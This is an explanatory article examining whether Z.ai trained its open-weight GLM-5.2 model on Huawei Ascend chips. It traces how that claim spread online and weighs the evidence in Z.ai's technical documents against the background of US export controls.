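# The report that GLM-5.2 was trained on Huawei chips, and what it means for US export controls

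## What are GLM-5.2, Huawei's Ascend chips and the US blacklist?

GLM-5.2 is a large language model that Z.ai, an AI company in Beijing, released in June 2026. It is open-weight, so anyone can download its parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, and run it on their own machines. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, reports that GLM-5.2 ranked first among open models and third among all models then available on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Technology news sites reported that Z.ai had trained it entirely on Ascend chips, designed by the Chinese company Huawei, and had used none from Nvidia, the American firm that dominates the market.

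The US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Z.ai has been on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, since January 2025. Supporters of these measures expect a shortage of good chips to slow Chinese AI. A leading model made without American chips would be evidence against that, but how strong the evidence is depends on which chips Z.ai used for each part of the work.

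### Z.ai and the GLM-5 family

Z.ai grew out of research by the Knowledge Engineering Group at Tsinghua University, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026). The company was founded in 2019 and was known as Zhipu AI outside China until 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Z.ai*. It listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 at a valuation of about HK$55.5 billion ($7.1 billion), according to Caixin's *China’s Zhipu AI Jumps in Hong Kong Debut* (2026). It changed its official English name from Knowledge Atlas Technology to Z.AI Co., Ltd. in July 2026, and older documents use the earlier names.

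GLM-5.2 is part of Z.ai's GLM-5 family, which the company has extended every two or three months. The first model, GLM-5, came out in February 2026 and was a major upgrade from GLM-4.5, released the year before. According to *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, Z.ai's page on the code-sharing site GitHub, GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, up from 355 billion, and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), up from 23 trillion. GLM-5.1 followed in April and was better at coding and at sustaining work on long tasks. GLM-5.2 came out in June, and GLM-5.3 on 14 August.

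GLM-5.2 is no longer Z.ai's newest model. On 23 November 2026, the company released GLM-5.4, which can read images, to subscribers of its coding service (TechNode, *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context*, 2026). GLM-5.4 has a new internal design, the Loop Transformer. The same day, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that Z.ai's managers expected to release GLM-5.5, with about three trillion parameters, in December (吕, *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出*, 2026).

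GLM-5.2 has the same headline size as GLM-5, 744 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active for any one token. Only some are active because the model has a mixture-of-experts design. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, the "experts", and for each token the model uses eight of them plus one that is always on. It therefore needs only as much arithmetic as a 40-billion-parameter model, but enough memory for all 744 billion parameters, which matters a good deal when chips are short of memory. Some pages give the size as 753 billion. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2*, a profile by a chip research firm, traces that figure to a count of every number in the downloadable file, whereas 744 billion is Z.ai's headline figure for the family.

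GLM-5.2 has a context window (the amount of text it can take into account at once) of one million tokens, five times that of GLM-5.1. Z.ai released the model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter or sell it as long as they keep the copyright notice.

### Training a model and running it

Making a language model and using it are separate jobs. In pre-training, which is part of making it, the model processes trillions of tokens of text, predicts each next token, and has its parameters adjusted to improve its predictions. This gives the model general skills that aren't tailored to a particular use.

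The cook then joins a restaurant, where the head chef orders dishes, tastes them and sends some back. This is like post-training. Developers show the model worked examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and the parameters shift towards whatever scored well. When the restaurant opens, the cook makes dinner for guests. This is like inference, also called serving, in which the finished model answers requests and its parameters no longer change.

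Between the first two stages, Z.ai adds mid-training, which works like pre-training but uses longer and more specialised material. *GLM-5* (GLM-5 Team, 2026), the technical report on GLM-5, gives a total of 27 trillion tokens for pre-training and 28.5 trillion for pre-training and mid-training combined, so mid-training accounted for about 5 percent of the text. Z.ai used it to extend the context window from 4,000 tokens to 200,000 and to train the model on records of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps.

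Post-training also involves a good deal of inference. In each practice attempt, or rollout, the model answers a request. It learns only afterwards, when software scores the attempt and updates the parameters. The GLM-5 Team built a system that separates generating rollouts from updating parameters so that neither has to wait for the other. A developer could in principle generate the rollouts on Huawei chips and do the updates on another make, or the reverse, and "trained on Huawei chips" would then be true of only half the process.

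### The chips, and moving a model between them

Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Huawei's Ascend processors are both AI accelerators, chips built to do the large matrix multiplications in language models. Huawei's main Ascend chips from 2023 to 2025 were the 910B and the 910C, which joins two processor dies in one package. These chips need software to turn a model's calculations into instructions the hardware can carry out. Nvidia's software is CUDA, which programmers have built on for almost two decades, so most AI code works on Nvidia chips first and on others only after extra work. Huawei's counterpart is CANN. Huawei also offers MindSpore, a framework for building and training models, but developers can instead use PyTorch, the framework most of the field uses, through an adapter for Ascend.

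Training a model produces a file of numbers, and the file contains no record of which chip computed them. A different make of chip can run the model if it has enough memory to hold the file and if someone has written software for each operation the model uses. The outputs may differ in the last decimal places because chips round differently, but for practical purposes it is the same model.

GLM-5.2, for example, can run on both NVIDIA's and Huawei's chips. NVIDIA (2026) has offered it on its website since 2 July, with a note that it optimises such models for its GPUs and CUDA libraries. vLLM is a free program for serving language models, and its *GLM-5.2* gives instructions for running the same weights on Huawei's Atlas 800 servers. In the format that Z.ai published, each parameter takes two bytes, so the model's 753 billion parameters fill about 1,500 gigabytes. An Atlas 800 A3 server has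 eight chips with 128 gigabytes each, or 1,024 in total, so the full model needs two servers. It fits on one if it is compressed to one byte per parameter.

Neither Nvidia's page nor the vLLM guide is evidence of whether Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 on Nvidia or Ascend chips. Training also places greater demands on hardware than serving a model does. The chips must store several extra numbers for every parameter to track how it is changing, and in a large run thousands of chips must exchange results for weeks without a fault that spoils the model. A company that can easily serve a model on Ascend chips might still be unable to train one on them, or might prefer not to.

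### The Entity List and the chip controls

Z.ai is subject to two separate US export restrictions, the Entity List and the chip controls. The Entity List names organisations that the Commerce Department considers a risk to national security or foreign policy, and sellers need a licence to send them goods that fall under US export rules. The chip controls restrict sales to any buyer in China of chips above certain performance limits, advanced chip-making equipment, and the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor in an AI accelerator. A Chinese start-up that isn't on any US blacklist can therefore buy an ordinary American server processor, but the chip controls still apply if it orders Nvidia's best GPUs. A supplier would need a licence to sell Z.ai even the server processor.

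Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019, and US controls on chipmaking equipment and memory affect how many Ascend chips it can have made and how good they are. US policy therefore also targets the chips that Z.ai reportedly used in place of American ones.

### Two questions about GLM-5.2's training

Z.ai built GLM-5.2 by further training the base model of GLM-5 rather than pre-training a new one, according to its founder, Tang Jie. At the company's half-year results briefing on 31 August 2026, an analyst told Z.ai's managers that the market thought they could "only do post-training", since several releases in a row had reused one base model. Tang accepted that the releases shared a base and defended the choice. He said Z.ai had finished training the GLM-5 series base, with roughly 745 billion parameters, in January 2026, and had decided then to use it for more than half a year. It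 had planned the mid-training and post-training of GLM-5.1, 5.2 and 5.3 in advance, he said. *智谱回应“只会后训练”质疑* (可, 2026), a report for the Chinese newspaper *National Business Daily*, describes the exchange. Tang had no obvious reason to invent the shared base, since critics were holding it against the company.

GLM-5.2 has a feature that GLM-5 lacked, IndexShare, which reduces the computation needed to process long texts. In GLM-5, a component called an indexer selects which earlier tokens the model should attend to when it processes a token, and it repeats the selection at each layer. With IndexShare, four consecutive layers share one selection. Z.ai says this cuts the arithmetic per token by a factor of 2.9 when the context is a million tokens long. Raschka, who writes explanations of model designs, points out that Z.ai introduced the change during continued mid-training so that the model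 could adapt to it. GLM-5.2 is therefore GLM-5's pre-trained base with further mid-training and new post-training.

This also explains why Z.ai and Tang use "base" differently. Z.ai writes on *GLM-5.3*, the model's download page, that the model "uses the same base model as GLM-5.2" and that every gain comes from post-training. "Base" there means the model after the extra mid-training, whereas Tang meant the earlier base that all four models share.

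The question of what hardware Z.ai used to train GLM-5.2 has two parts. The first is what it used to pre-train the base that GLM-5.2 shares with GLM-5, 5.1 and 5.3. Pre-training ended in January 2026, five months before GLM-5.2 appeared, so only hardware Z.ai could use by then is relevant. Because the models share this base, evidence about how any of them was pre-trained applies equally to GLM-5.2. The second part is what Z.ai used for the mid-training and post-training that turned the base into GLM-5.2. These stages were specific to GLM-5.2, and *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* lists the model's specific training data and methods as undisclosed.

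The claim that Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Huawei chips is true only if the company used Ascend for both pre-training and the later training. It is quite possible that Z.ai used a mix of chips. If it pre-trained the base model on Nvidia GPUs and did the later training on Ascend, someone at the company could say in good faith that it had trained GLM-5.2 on Huawei chips, even though it had used American chips for all 27 trillion tokens of pre-training.

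## Where did the claim that GLM-5.2 was trained on Huawei chips come from?

The claim appears to have started on an unofficial website about GLM-5 in February 2026, four months before Z.ai released GLM-5.2. When Z.ai announced GLM-5 and GLM-5.2, it talked about running them on Chinese chips but, as far as the press coverage shows, did not name the chips it had trained them on. The training claim spread, and by late June several news sites were attributing it to Z.ai. Z.ai may have mentioned its training hardware in a stock exchange filing, or its chief executive, Zhang Peng, or founder, Tang Jie, may have done so in an interview, but no such statement has surfaced in the coverage.

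### The unofficial websites

Shortly before Z.ai released GLM-5 on 11 February, developers noticed code for the model in a proposed change to vLLM, a free program for serving language models. According to BestHub's *Inside GLM-5*, they estimated from the code that the model had about 745 billion parameters, with roughly 44 billion active for each token. These estimates were close to Z.ai's official figures of 744 billion and 40 billion.

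The small errors help trace the training claim. The figure of 44 billion active parameters is wrong, and a writer who gives it probably got it from the leaked code or from someone who did. The total of 745 billion isn't much help, since it is almost right and Tang has used it himself.

The link-sharing site Feedbagel quotes both early figures from glm5.net. Glm5.net appears to be unofficial, and its owner is unclear. Feedbagel's *Zhipu AI Launches GLM-5* listed it as three months old at the start of June, so it probably dates from February.

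A second site with almost the same wording was online by 12 February, and this one claims that Z.ai trained GLM-5 entirely on Ascend chips with MindSpore, Huawei's framework. It names no owner and gives no source for the claim. It says GLM-5 is already available through Z.ai's platform, but describes the downloadable weights and the MIT licence as "expected". Z.ai released the model under that licence on 11 February, so somebody probably wrote most of the page before then and didn't update it.

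The writer seems unlikely to have had inside information. Someone whom Z.ai had told about its training hardware would probably also have known how many parameters the model uses per token. The page's timeline has training nearing completion in January, which fits what Tang told analysts in August. But according to BestHub, Tang had been hinting at the release date before February, so the writer could have guessed the schedule without a leak.

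If the claim is a mistake, it may have come from a mix-up with GLM-Image, a small image generator that Z.ai did train on Ascend chips. Z.ai announced this on 14 January, saying it had used MindSpore and Huawei's Atlas 800T A2 server, The Edge Singapore reported. Somebody writing a page on GLM-5 three or four weeks later could easily have assumed that the next model used the same hardware and software. This is only a guess, but it would explain why the page specifically mentions MindSpore.

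### How the claim spread and gained a number

Other websites repeated the training claim within days. Some mixed the early parameter figures with the official ones from the model card, the description that Z.ai published with the GLM-5 download. Sebastian Crossa, a co-founder of the model comparison site LLM Stats, did this in an article on the release, as did an unnamed writer for Intelligibberish, a small AI news site, on 22 February. By the end of March the claim had also appeared on Awesome AI Radar, a personal page that tracks AI releases.

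| Page | Date (2026) | Total parameters | Active parameters | Hardware named for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BestHub | Before release | 745 billion | 44 billion | None |
| Second unofficial site | By 12 February | 745 billion | 44 billion | Ascend, with MindSpore |
| Z.ai's model card | February | 744 billion | 40 billion | None; Ascend appears under deployment |
| LLM Stats | Undated | 744 billion | 44 billion | Ascend |
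| Intelligibberish | 22 February | 744 billion | 44 billion | 100,000 Ascend 910Bs, with MindSpore |
| Awesome AI Radar | By 31 March | 744 billion | 40 billion | 100,000 Ascend 910Bs |

Writers who started from the early text and corrected only the headline number would have ended up with the combination of 744 and 44. By late March both numbers were right, so readers could no longer use them to trace the source of the training claim.

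The Intelligibberish article seems to be the earliest dated page with the figure of 100,000 Ascend 910B chips, but it gives no source. The second unofficial site had only mentioned "Ascend chips", so the chip model and quantity were added within about ten days, without any evidence. AI Productivity's *China's GLM-5 Matches Frontier Models on Key Benchmarks Using Zero Nvidia Chips*, which is undated, opens with the same figure. A cluster that large would have been news in its own right, so it's odd that the figure first appeared on a minor website eleven days after the launch.

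When writers cited a source for the training claim, the source didn't always support it. Machine Herald (2026), a news site that credits its article on GLM-5 to the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, attributed the claim on 16 February to two other sites, WinBuzzer and Digital Applied. But Digital Applied's article (2026), dated 11 February, describes only "confirmed domestic chip deployment support". Either Digital Applied later changed its article or Machine Herald misread it.

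Noqta's *Zhipu AI Releases GLM-5*, bylined "AI Bot", gives the official parameter counts. It also repeats the second unofficial site's phrase about "full independence from US-manufactured semiconductor hardware", which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Software that summarises web pages can copy a claim many times in a few days, so the number of sites that carried this one is very weak evidence that it's true. Some writers were more careful. Machine Herald added "if confirmed independently", and AI-Radar, an unrelated Italian site, called the claim a rumour.

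### What Z.ai announced in February

Reuters covered the launch on 11 February, using Z.ai's press release. It reported that Z.ai had developed GLM-5 "using domestically manufactured chips for inference", including Huawei's Ascend and products from Moore Threads, Cambricon and Kunlunxin. This is confusing because inference mostly happens after a model has been developed. The next paragraph adds to the confusion by saying that Beijing wants Chinese firms to use domestic chips "for training and inference", which describes government policy, not GLM-5.

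The post *China's First Public AI Company Ships a Frontier Model*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, turned this into a much stronger claim. It cites Reuters as reporting that Z.ai trained GLM-5 entirely on Ascend chips with MindSpore and without any Nvidia hardware. The Reuters report contains no such claim and doesn't mention MindSpore, so at least the MindSpore detail must have come from somewhere else. The post does say that Z.ai hadn't confirmed the claim, but it ends by crediting GLM-5, without a caveat, with achieving its results "on domestic Chinese hardware under U.S. sanctions".

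Soon after the launch, the users erwald and cherryteastain disagreed about the same Reuters sentence on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. In cherryteastain's reading, "for inference" described the chips, meaning that Huawei and the others had designed them for inference and Z.ai had now used them for training too. The grammar allows this reading, and it fits the verb "developed", which would be a strange word for merely serving a model.

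But erwald was "like 95% sure" that Z.ai had trained GLM-5 on Nvidia chips, or at least not on Ascends, and gave four reasons:

- Z.ai's blog post on GLM-5 speaks of "deploying" the model on chips from Huawei and six other Chinese makers, and doesn't mention training on them.
- The *South China Morning Post* had reported in January, citing one unnamed source, that nobody yet knew whether Ascend chips would work well for training Z.ai's flagship language models, GLM-5 among them.
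- Z.ai had made a fuss about training a small image model on Ascend chips, and would have "shouted it from the rooftops" if it had done the same with GLM-5.
- Ascend chips "just aren't that good".

The blog post largely settles what Reuters meant. Its list of chips overlaps with the one in the Reuters report, and the word "deploying" makes cherryteastain's reading unlikely. But Z.ai could also have trained the model on Ascend chips and not mentioned it, so the post doesn't establish which chips were used for training.

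The January newspaper report is stronger evidence against the claim than erwald suggested. Tang has since said that Z.ai finished training the GLM-5 base that month. If people close to the company still didn't know in January whether Ascend chips were good enough for GLM-5, it's hard to see how Z.ai could have been finishing a 27-trillion-token pre-training run on them. But the report relies on one anonymous person, who may not have known what Z.ai's training team was doing.

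The argument that Z.ai would have publicized training GLM-5 on Huawei chips is stronger than most arguments from silence, which are often poor because companies keep quiet about many things. Z.ai had announced a model trained on Ascend chips only four weeks earlier, so it evidently had no policy against discussing the subject, and training GLM-5 on them would have been a far greater achievement. The remark about the quality of Ascend chips is the weakest of the four arguments as it stands, because erwald gave no figures for what a run of this size would need.

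### The story returns in June

GLM-5.2 reached subscribers to Z.ai's coding service on 13 June, and Z.ai published the weights on 17 June. *China Securities Journal* reported the company's announcement that morning. Z.ai promoted GLM-5.2 as running on Chinese computing platforms from "Day 0". It said it had adapted the model for inference on chips from Huawei and seven other Chinese makers, and was using several Chinese platforms to serve it online. It also expected Huawei's Ascend 950 supernodes, large systems of linked chips due later in the year, to give GLM-5.2 a strong computing base. iFeng's *智谱AI开源GLM-5.2* (2026) listed the same eight chip makers, again for online inference.

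Neither report mentions training hardware. Z.ai clearly wanted to associate the model with Chinese chips, and even promoted a Huawei product that wasn't yet on sale. If the company had trained GLM-5.2 on Huawei chips, it would be strange to leave that out, since it would have been the most impressive claim it could make on the subject.

The English-language coverage went further. The South Korean site Digital Today, citing an 18 June article on GLM-5.2 by the cryptocurrency news site Decrypt, reported that Z.ai said it had used only Ascend accelerators for training and no Nvidia hardware. Particle's *Z.ai Releases GLM-5.2 Open-Weight Model Trained on Huawei Chips*, a news aggregator summary, also attributed the claim to the company.

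The best-known version of the claim is in *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*, which Luke James wrote for Tom's Hardware on 30 June. In the first paragraph, James writes that Z.ai has "purportedly" trained the model entirely on Ascend chips. Further down, he drops that caution and writes that Z.ai "says" it trained the GLM-5 family on roughly 100,000 Ascend 910B processors, using MindSpore, with no Nvidia chips at any stage. He doesn't identify where or when Z.ai said this. The chip model, quantity and framework match those in the Intelligibberish article of 22 February, so the passage probably derives, perhaps through several other pages, from what was circulating then.

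Two days later, The Next Web's *A cheap Chinese AI model is closing in on Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) stated as fact that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 on Chinese chips, and used "reportedly" only for the figure of 100,000. Readers would think that only the size of the cluster was in doubt, not the make of the chips.

The claim was also originally about a different model, GLM-5. Z.ai did the mid-training and post-training of GLM-5.2 in the months after the February web articles appeared, so those articles can't show which chips it used for these stages. The June articles offer no new evidence about them.

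Some headlines probably added to the confusion. Tom's Hardware describes GLM-5.2 as "powered by Huawei silicon", and Nolan uses a similar phrase in *Zhipu Shipped a 1M Open-Weight Frontier on Huawei Silicon*. Both phrases would be accurate if Z.ai only served the model on Ascend chips, but many readers will have taken them to be about training.

### Why so many people were paying attention

GLM-5.2 came out the day after a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw the model's strongest American competitor, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 10 June, according to Tom's Hardware. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop supplying Fable 5, and the closely related Mythos 5, to any foreign national. Officials cited a technique for getting round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had exposed only minor, known vulnerabilities.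 It could not keep the models running for Americans alone, so it disabled them for everyone until 1 July.

The order came on a Friday evening in Washington, and Z.ai began rolling out GLM-5.2 the next day. Nolan wrote that the two events were "not strictly connected" but that people would, and should, read them as connected. The United States had used export controls to withdraw an American model from the whole world, while a company on the US trade blacklist was about to give away a rival that anyone could download. The claim that Z.ai had built its model without American chips made the contrast stronger, because it implied that a second set of export controls had also failed.

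With Fable 5 gone, GLM-5.2 also moved up the rankings. It was second to Fable 5 on Code Arena's front-end coding leaderboard, where people compare models' work without knowing which model produced it. In its 17 June announcement, Z.ai claimed first place there among "available" models, which presumably excluded Fable 5. Anastasios Angelopoulos of Arena, which runs the leaderboard, told Fortune (2026) that restricting an American model can immediately create an opening for a Chinese competitor.

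GLM-5.2's low price also drew interest. Tom's Hardware reports that in one test of long office tasks, Fable 5 scored well above GLM-5.2 but cost an average of $31 per task, compared with $2.40 for GLM-5.2. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, called GLM-5.2 "as good as the currently available models from OpenAI and Anthropic". The Next Web points out that only weeks earlier he had estimated the American lead over Chinese labs at six to nine months.

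Z.ai's shares rose as much as 48 percent to HK$1,620 on Monday 15 June, the first trading day after the launch, according to Chang's *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm launches open-source GLM-5.2 model*. They gained another 16 percent on 17 June, which TMTPost's *智谱开源GLM-5.2国产算力全面适配，大涨16%* linked to the release of the weights and to the Chinese platforms serving the model. On 22 June they reached HK$2,980, which valued the company at more than HK$1 trillion (about $128 billion), roughly eighteen times its valuation when it listed in January.

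Z.ai's share price is poor evidence on whether the training claim is true. The first jump came before the articles by Decrypt and Tom's Hardware, and investors had other good reasons to buy, including the model's scores and the sudden absence of Fable 5. But the rally does matter for interpreting Z.ai's silence. The company had every reason to confirm the claim if it was true, since the industry was watching, but correcting a false claim would have spoiled a flattering story while the shares were rising. So the lack of a denial is weak evidence for the claim, and the lack of a confirmation is somewhat stronger evidence against it.

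The claim continued to circulate after the rally. Parse (2026), a company that tracks what AI chatbots say about products, published a profile of GLM-5 in August that still gives its size as 745 billion parameters and describes it as "trained entirely on Huawei Ascend chips". The profile also lists GLM-Image, the image generator that Z.ai did announce as trained on Ascend, as a variant of GLM-5.

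## What do Z.ai's technical documents show about the training hardware?

Z.ai's technical documents don't name the chips it used to train GLM-5 or GLM-5.2. Several engineering details in them fit Nvidia's chips better than Huawei's, but most of these concern reinforcement learning, which comes near the end of training. The documents reveal very little about pre-training, when the model processes most of its text.

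### What the documents leave out

The fullest account is the technical report *GLM-5*, which Z.ai published with Tsinghua University in February 2026. It gives the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, for every stage of building the base model. It also gives the batch size for one short stage, 14 sequences of 202,752 tokens per step. But the report and its appendices don't give the make or number of the training chips or the length of the run, and they never mention MindSpore.

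The documents on GLM-5.2 also don't identify the training hardware. Z.ai's GitHub page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, covers downloads, number formats and software for serving and fine-tuning the models, but not the hardware Z.ai trained them on. SemiAnalysis's profile of GLM-5.2, compiled largely from Z.ai's model card and blog post, lists Ascend only among the systems that can serve the model.

Some writers have treated the matter as settled anyway. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which now covers models up to 2026, states that GLM-5 was trained entirely on Ascend 910B chips, with "zero dependency on NVIDIA hardware". The technical report doesn't support this claim.

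The technical report's wording doesn't help much to identify the training hardware either. The training sections refer to "GPU" memory and utilisation, while the section on Ascend refers to "NPUs", Huawei's usual term. That could suggest two kinds of hardware, but the introduction includes Ascend among "Chinese GPU ecosystems", so "GPU" in the training sections could mean a chip of any make.

### The section on Chinese chips

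*GLM-5* has a section on Chinese chips, with Ascend as the worked example. The whole section is about running the finished model: compressing the parameters to fit on one server, writing faster routines and scheduling requests. Training also requires the chips to work backwards through the layers after each forward pass to calculate how each parameter should change, and the team describes no Ascend routines for that. The team also compresses the experts, which hold most of the parameters, to four-bit integers. These have only 16 possible values, far too few to record the tiny changes that training makes.

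Z.ai prepared the model for this compression by simulating four-bit rounding during supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training that uses worked examples. The company was evidently planning for cheap deployment while it was still training the model, but it could have run the simulation on any make of chip.

The omission of training here counts against the claim that GLM-5.2 was trained on Huawei chips, as does Z.ai's silence in its launch announcements. Z.ai could have had commercial reasons not to discuss its supply of Huawei chips, but it has a more obvious reason not to disclose any use of Nvidia chips, because it is on the Entity List.

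### FP8 in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a few very long rollouts can delay everything else. To finish them sooner, the GLM-5 team generated rollouts in FP8, a number format that uses one byte per parameter instead of two. Generating one token for a single request then requires reading about 40 gigabytes of active parameters from memory instead of 80. A chip with built-in FP8 support can also do the arithmetic faster.

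Engineers generally believe that the Ascend 910B and 910C lack built-in support for FP8 arithmetic, though it would take a Huawei specification to confirm this. A chip without that support can still store numbers in FP8 and convert them to a larger format before multiplying. This reduces the amount of data to read but adds a conversion step, and eight-bit integers are a better option on Ascend chips. When Z.ai adapted GLM-5 for deployment on Ascend, it used four-bit integers for the parameters in the experts and eight-bit integers for those in the attention and other standard blocks, although it also publishes an FP8 version of the model. If Ascend chips had generated the rollouts, the team would probably have used integers there too.

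For GLM-5.2 itself, SemiAnalysis cites Z.ai's blog post as saying that the company's reinforcement learning system keeps its KV cache in FP8. The KV cache stores a model's intermediate results for text it has already processed, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. The FP8 cache is a weaker clue, because storing numbers in FP8 doesn't require FP8 arithmetic.

The number of devices per server doesn't show whether the chips were Nvidia's or Huawei's. The GLM-5 team gives an example of its rollout system with 64 devices spread over eight servers. Eight per server is the usual Nvidia arrangement, but Huawei's Ascend servers can also have eight. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025), on a family of Chinese language models, describes a cluster with eight Ascend chips in each server.

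### The top-k problem

In *GLM-5*, the most telling detail about the training hardware is a bug that the team found during reinforcement learning. It involves the indexer, which scores every earlier token and keeps the highest-scoring ones for the model to attend to, an operation called top-k selection. *IndexCache* (Bai, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Tsinghua and Z.ai, gives the number kept as 2,048. In a text of 200,000 tokens, the model attends to about 1 percent of them at each step.

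SGLang, the program Z.ai used to generate rollouts, came with a fast top-k routine written in CUDA. The routine was non-deterministic, so it could select different tokens from the same scores. A likely cause is that when several tokens tie at the cut-off, a routine that runs on thousands of parallel threads may keep whichever tokens arrive first, and that order can change from run to run.

Users of a finished model would hardly notice the difference, since the affected tokens matter about equally. Reinforcement learning is more sensitive because two programs process the same text. The serving program generates a rollout and records the probability it gave each token. The training program then recalculates those probabilities, and the learning rule uses the ratio between the two. Suppose the serving program gave a token a probability of 0.6, but the training program selects different earlier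 tokens and gets 0.2. The ratio is one-third, although the model hasn't changed.

Z.ai guarded against this by discarding any token whose ratio fell below one-half or rose above two. This would catch the token in this example but not smaller errors, which can build up from one update to the next. With the non-deterministic routines, the model's performance collapsed within a few steps. Its entropy also fell sharply, meaning its choices became much less varied, which leaves reinforcement learning with little to learn from.

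The standard remedy for a similar problem in mixture-of-experts models is to record which experts the serving program used for each token and make the training program use the same ones. But GLM-5 selects eight experts per token in a layer, while the indexer selects 2,048 earlier tokens, so the records would be 256 times as long. The team instead switched to torch.topk, PyTorch's standard routine, which was slightly slower but always made the same selection.

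Ascend chips can't run CUDA code. Z.ai saw the CUDA routine ruin a training run and found that torch.topk was only slightly slower, so it must have done some reinforcement learning on other hardware. Nvidia GPUs are the obvious candidate, but some Chinese makers, including Moore Threads, offer tools that translate CUDA code for their own chips. The finding is therefore stronger evidence that the hardware wasn't Huawei's than that it was Nvidia's.

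The team presents the finding as a lesson from "very large-scale" reinforcement learning, though the comparison could have come from a small experiment, with the main run taking place on Ascend chips. The final choice of torch.topk fits either make of chip, because PyTorch works on Ascend through an adapter. But the team reports that CUDA routines and routines written in TileLang, a specialised programming language, both failed, and doesn't discuss whether the top-k routine it had written for deployment on Ascend was deterministic. Anyone training on Ascend chips would have needed to know that.

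### What slime runs on

Z.ai runs its reinforcement learning on slime, a framework that it developed and released as open source. According to its documentation, slime connects Nvidia's Megatron, which updates the model's parameters, with SGLang, which generates rollouts. The standard version is built for Nvidia GPUs, and the project also has a guide for GPUs from the American company AMD.

Both programs can run on Ascend chips with extra software. SGLang has an Ascend version, and Huawei's MindSpeed library adapts Megatron. Huawei has combined these in a port of the framework, *slime-ascend*. The port's news list has only one entry, dated 19 March 2026, five weeks after Z.ai released GLM-5. It announces support for three small models. The largest, GLM-4.7-Flash, has about 30 billion parameters, one twenty-fifth as many as GLM-5.

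This makes it less likely that Z.ai used Ascend chips for GLM-5's reinforcement learning, since a port that had only reached small models in March was probably not ready for GLM-5 over the winter. But the two companies could have had a private version earlier. The argument is also weaker for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, three months after the public port appeared.

The use of slime is stronger evidence against MindSpore, which several versions of the story mention. Slime trains models with Megatron, which is built on PyTorch, so any account in which Z.ai used MindSpore for every stage of GLM-5 is wrong about reinforcement learning. Z.ai could have pre-trained the model in MindSpore and then converted it to PyTorch, but it would have had to build and test the model in both frameworks, and nothing in the technical report suggests that it did.

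### "Other hardware"

*GLM-5* says in one sentence that DeepSeek, another Chinese AI company, chose the number of attention heads in its V3 model to suit Nvidia's H800, and that this number is "inappropriate for other hardware". This looks at first like a hint about Z.ai's training hardware, because if Z.ai designed its model for other hardware, it might not have had H800s.

Attention heads are parts of a layer that each compare the current token with earlier ones in their own way. GLM-5 stores 576 numbers for each earlier token, and all the heads share them. When the model generates text, the chip reads those numbers from memory once, then every head does its own calculation with them, so extra heads add arithmetic but little reading. A chip can handle many heads if its arithmetic is fast enough relative to its memory; otherwise the arithmetic becomes the bottleneck.

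Z.ai cut the number of heads by a third, to 64, and made each one wider. The comparison step now takes about 37,000 multiplications for each earlier token the model attends to, down from 55,000. But the team says the change left the amount of computation in training the same. The change helps when the model generates text, either for customers or in rollouts, so the sentence is not evidence that Z.ai pre-trained the model on one make of chip rather than another.

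The "other hardware" needn't be Chinese, either. Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, has much less arithmetic speed than the H800 but faster memory, so fewer heads would help it a good deal. The sentence does show that before pre-training began, Z.ai was planning to run GLM-5 on something other than H800s, because the number of heads has to be fixed by then.

### How far the clues go

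For GLM-5's reinforcement learning, the evidence against an all-Huawei run is fairly strong. Such a run would mean that Z.ai found and fixed the top-k bug on other chips, then moved the work to Ascend and published the fix without mentioning the move. It would also mean that Z.ai used FP8 for rollouts on chips better suited to integers. This is possible, but it's much simpler to suppose that Z.ai used Nvidia GPUs for at least part of the work.

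The evidence is weaker for GLM-5.2's own post-training, which took place months later. Z.ai still used slime and FP8, and companies don't usually move a working system to different chips without a good reason, though a shortage of Nvidia chips would be one.

The documents are weak evidence about which chips Z.ai used for pre-training. The infrastructure section of the technical report mostly describes ways to save memory. For example, the team divided the gradients, the numbers used to update each parameter, among many chips, and moved intermediate results to the host computer's memory until the chips needed them. It also reduced the number of layers so that the chips would spend less time exchanging data. These measures would help on either Nvidia or Ascend chips. Some come from work by Megatron's developers, but they are published and other frameworks can use them too.

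Z.ai could therefore have pre-trained the base model on Ascend chips and done the reinforcement learning on Nvidia chips, which would be consistent with every detail in the report. The reverse is harder to reconcile with the report, at least for GLM-5, because the clues against the use of Huawei chips come from the later stages of training. If Z.ai used Huawei chips only after pre-training, it probably started with GLM-5.1 or GLM-5.2.

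Splitting reinforcement learning itself between two makes of chip would be awkward, because different chips round numbers differently, which creates the same kind of mismatch as the top-k bug. SemiAnalysis reports that for GLM-5.3, Z.ai kept the log probabilities from the training and serving programs within roughly one ten-millionth of each other. Such close agreement would be very hard to get between an Nvidia chip and a Huawei one, so Z.ai probably used a single make to run both programs. The figure doesn't show which make, and Z.ai may have worked differently on GLM-5.2.

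### What would settle the question

Z.ai could settle most of this by publishing a short table with the type and number of chips used in each stage of training, the total chip-hours, and the utilisation (the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieved). Outsiders could then check the figures against each other, and a false one would be hard to reconcile with the rest. Chip-hours multiplied by peak speed and utilisation should roughly equal the computation that a model with 40 billion active parameters needs to train on 28.5 trillion tokens.

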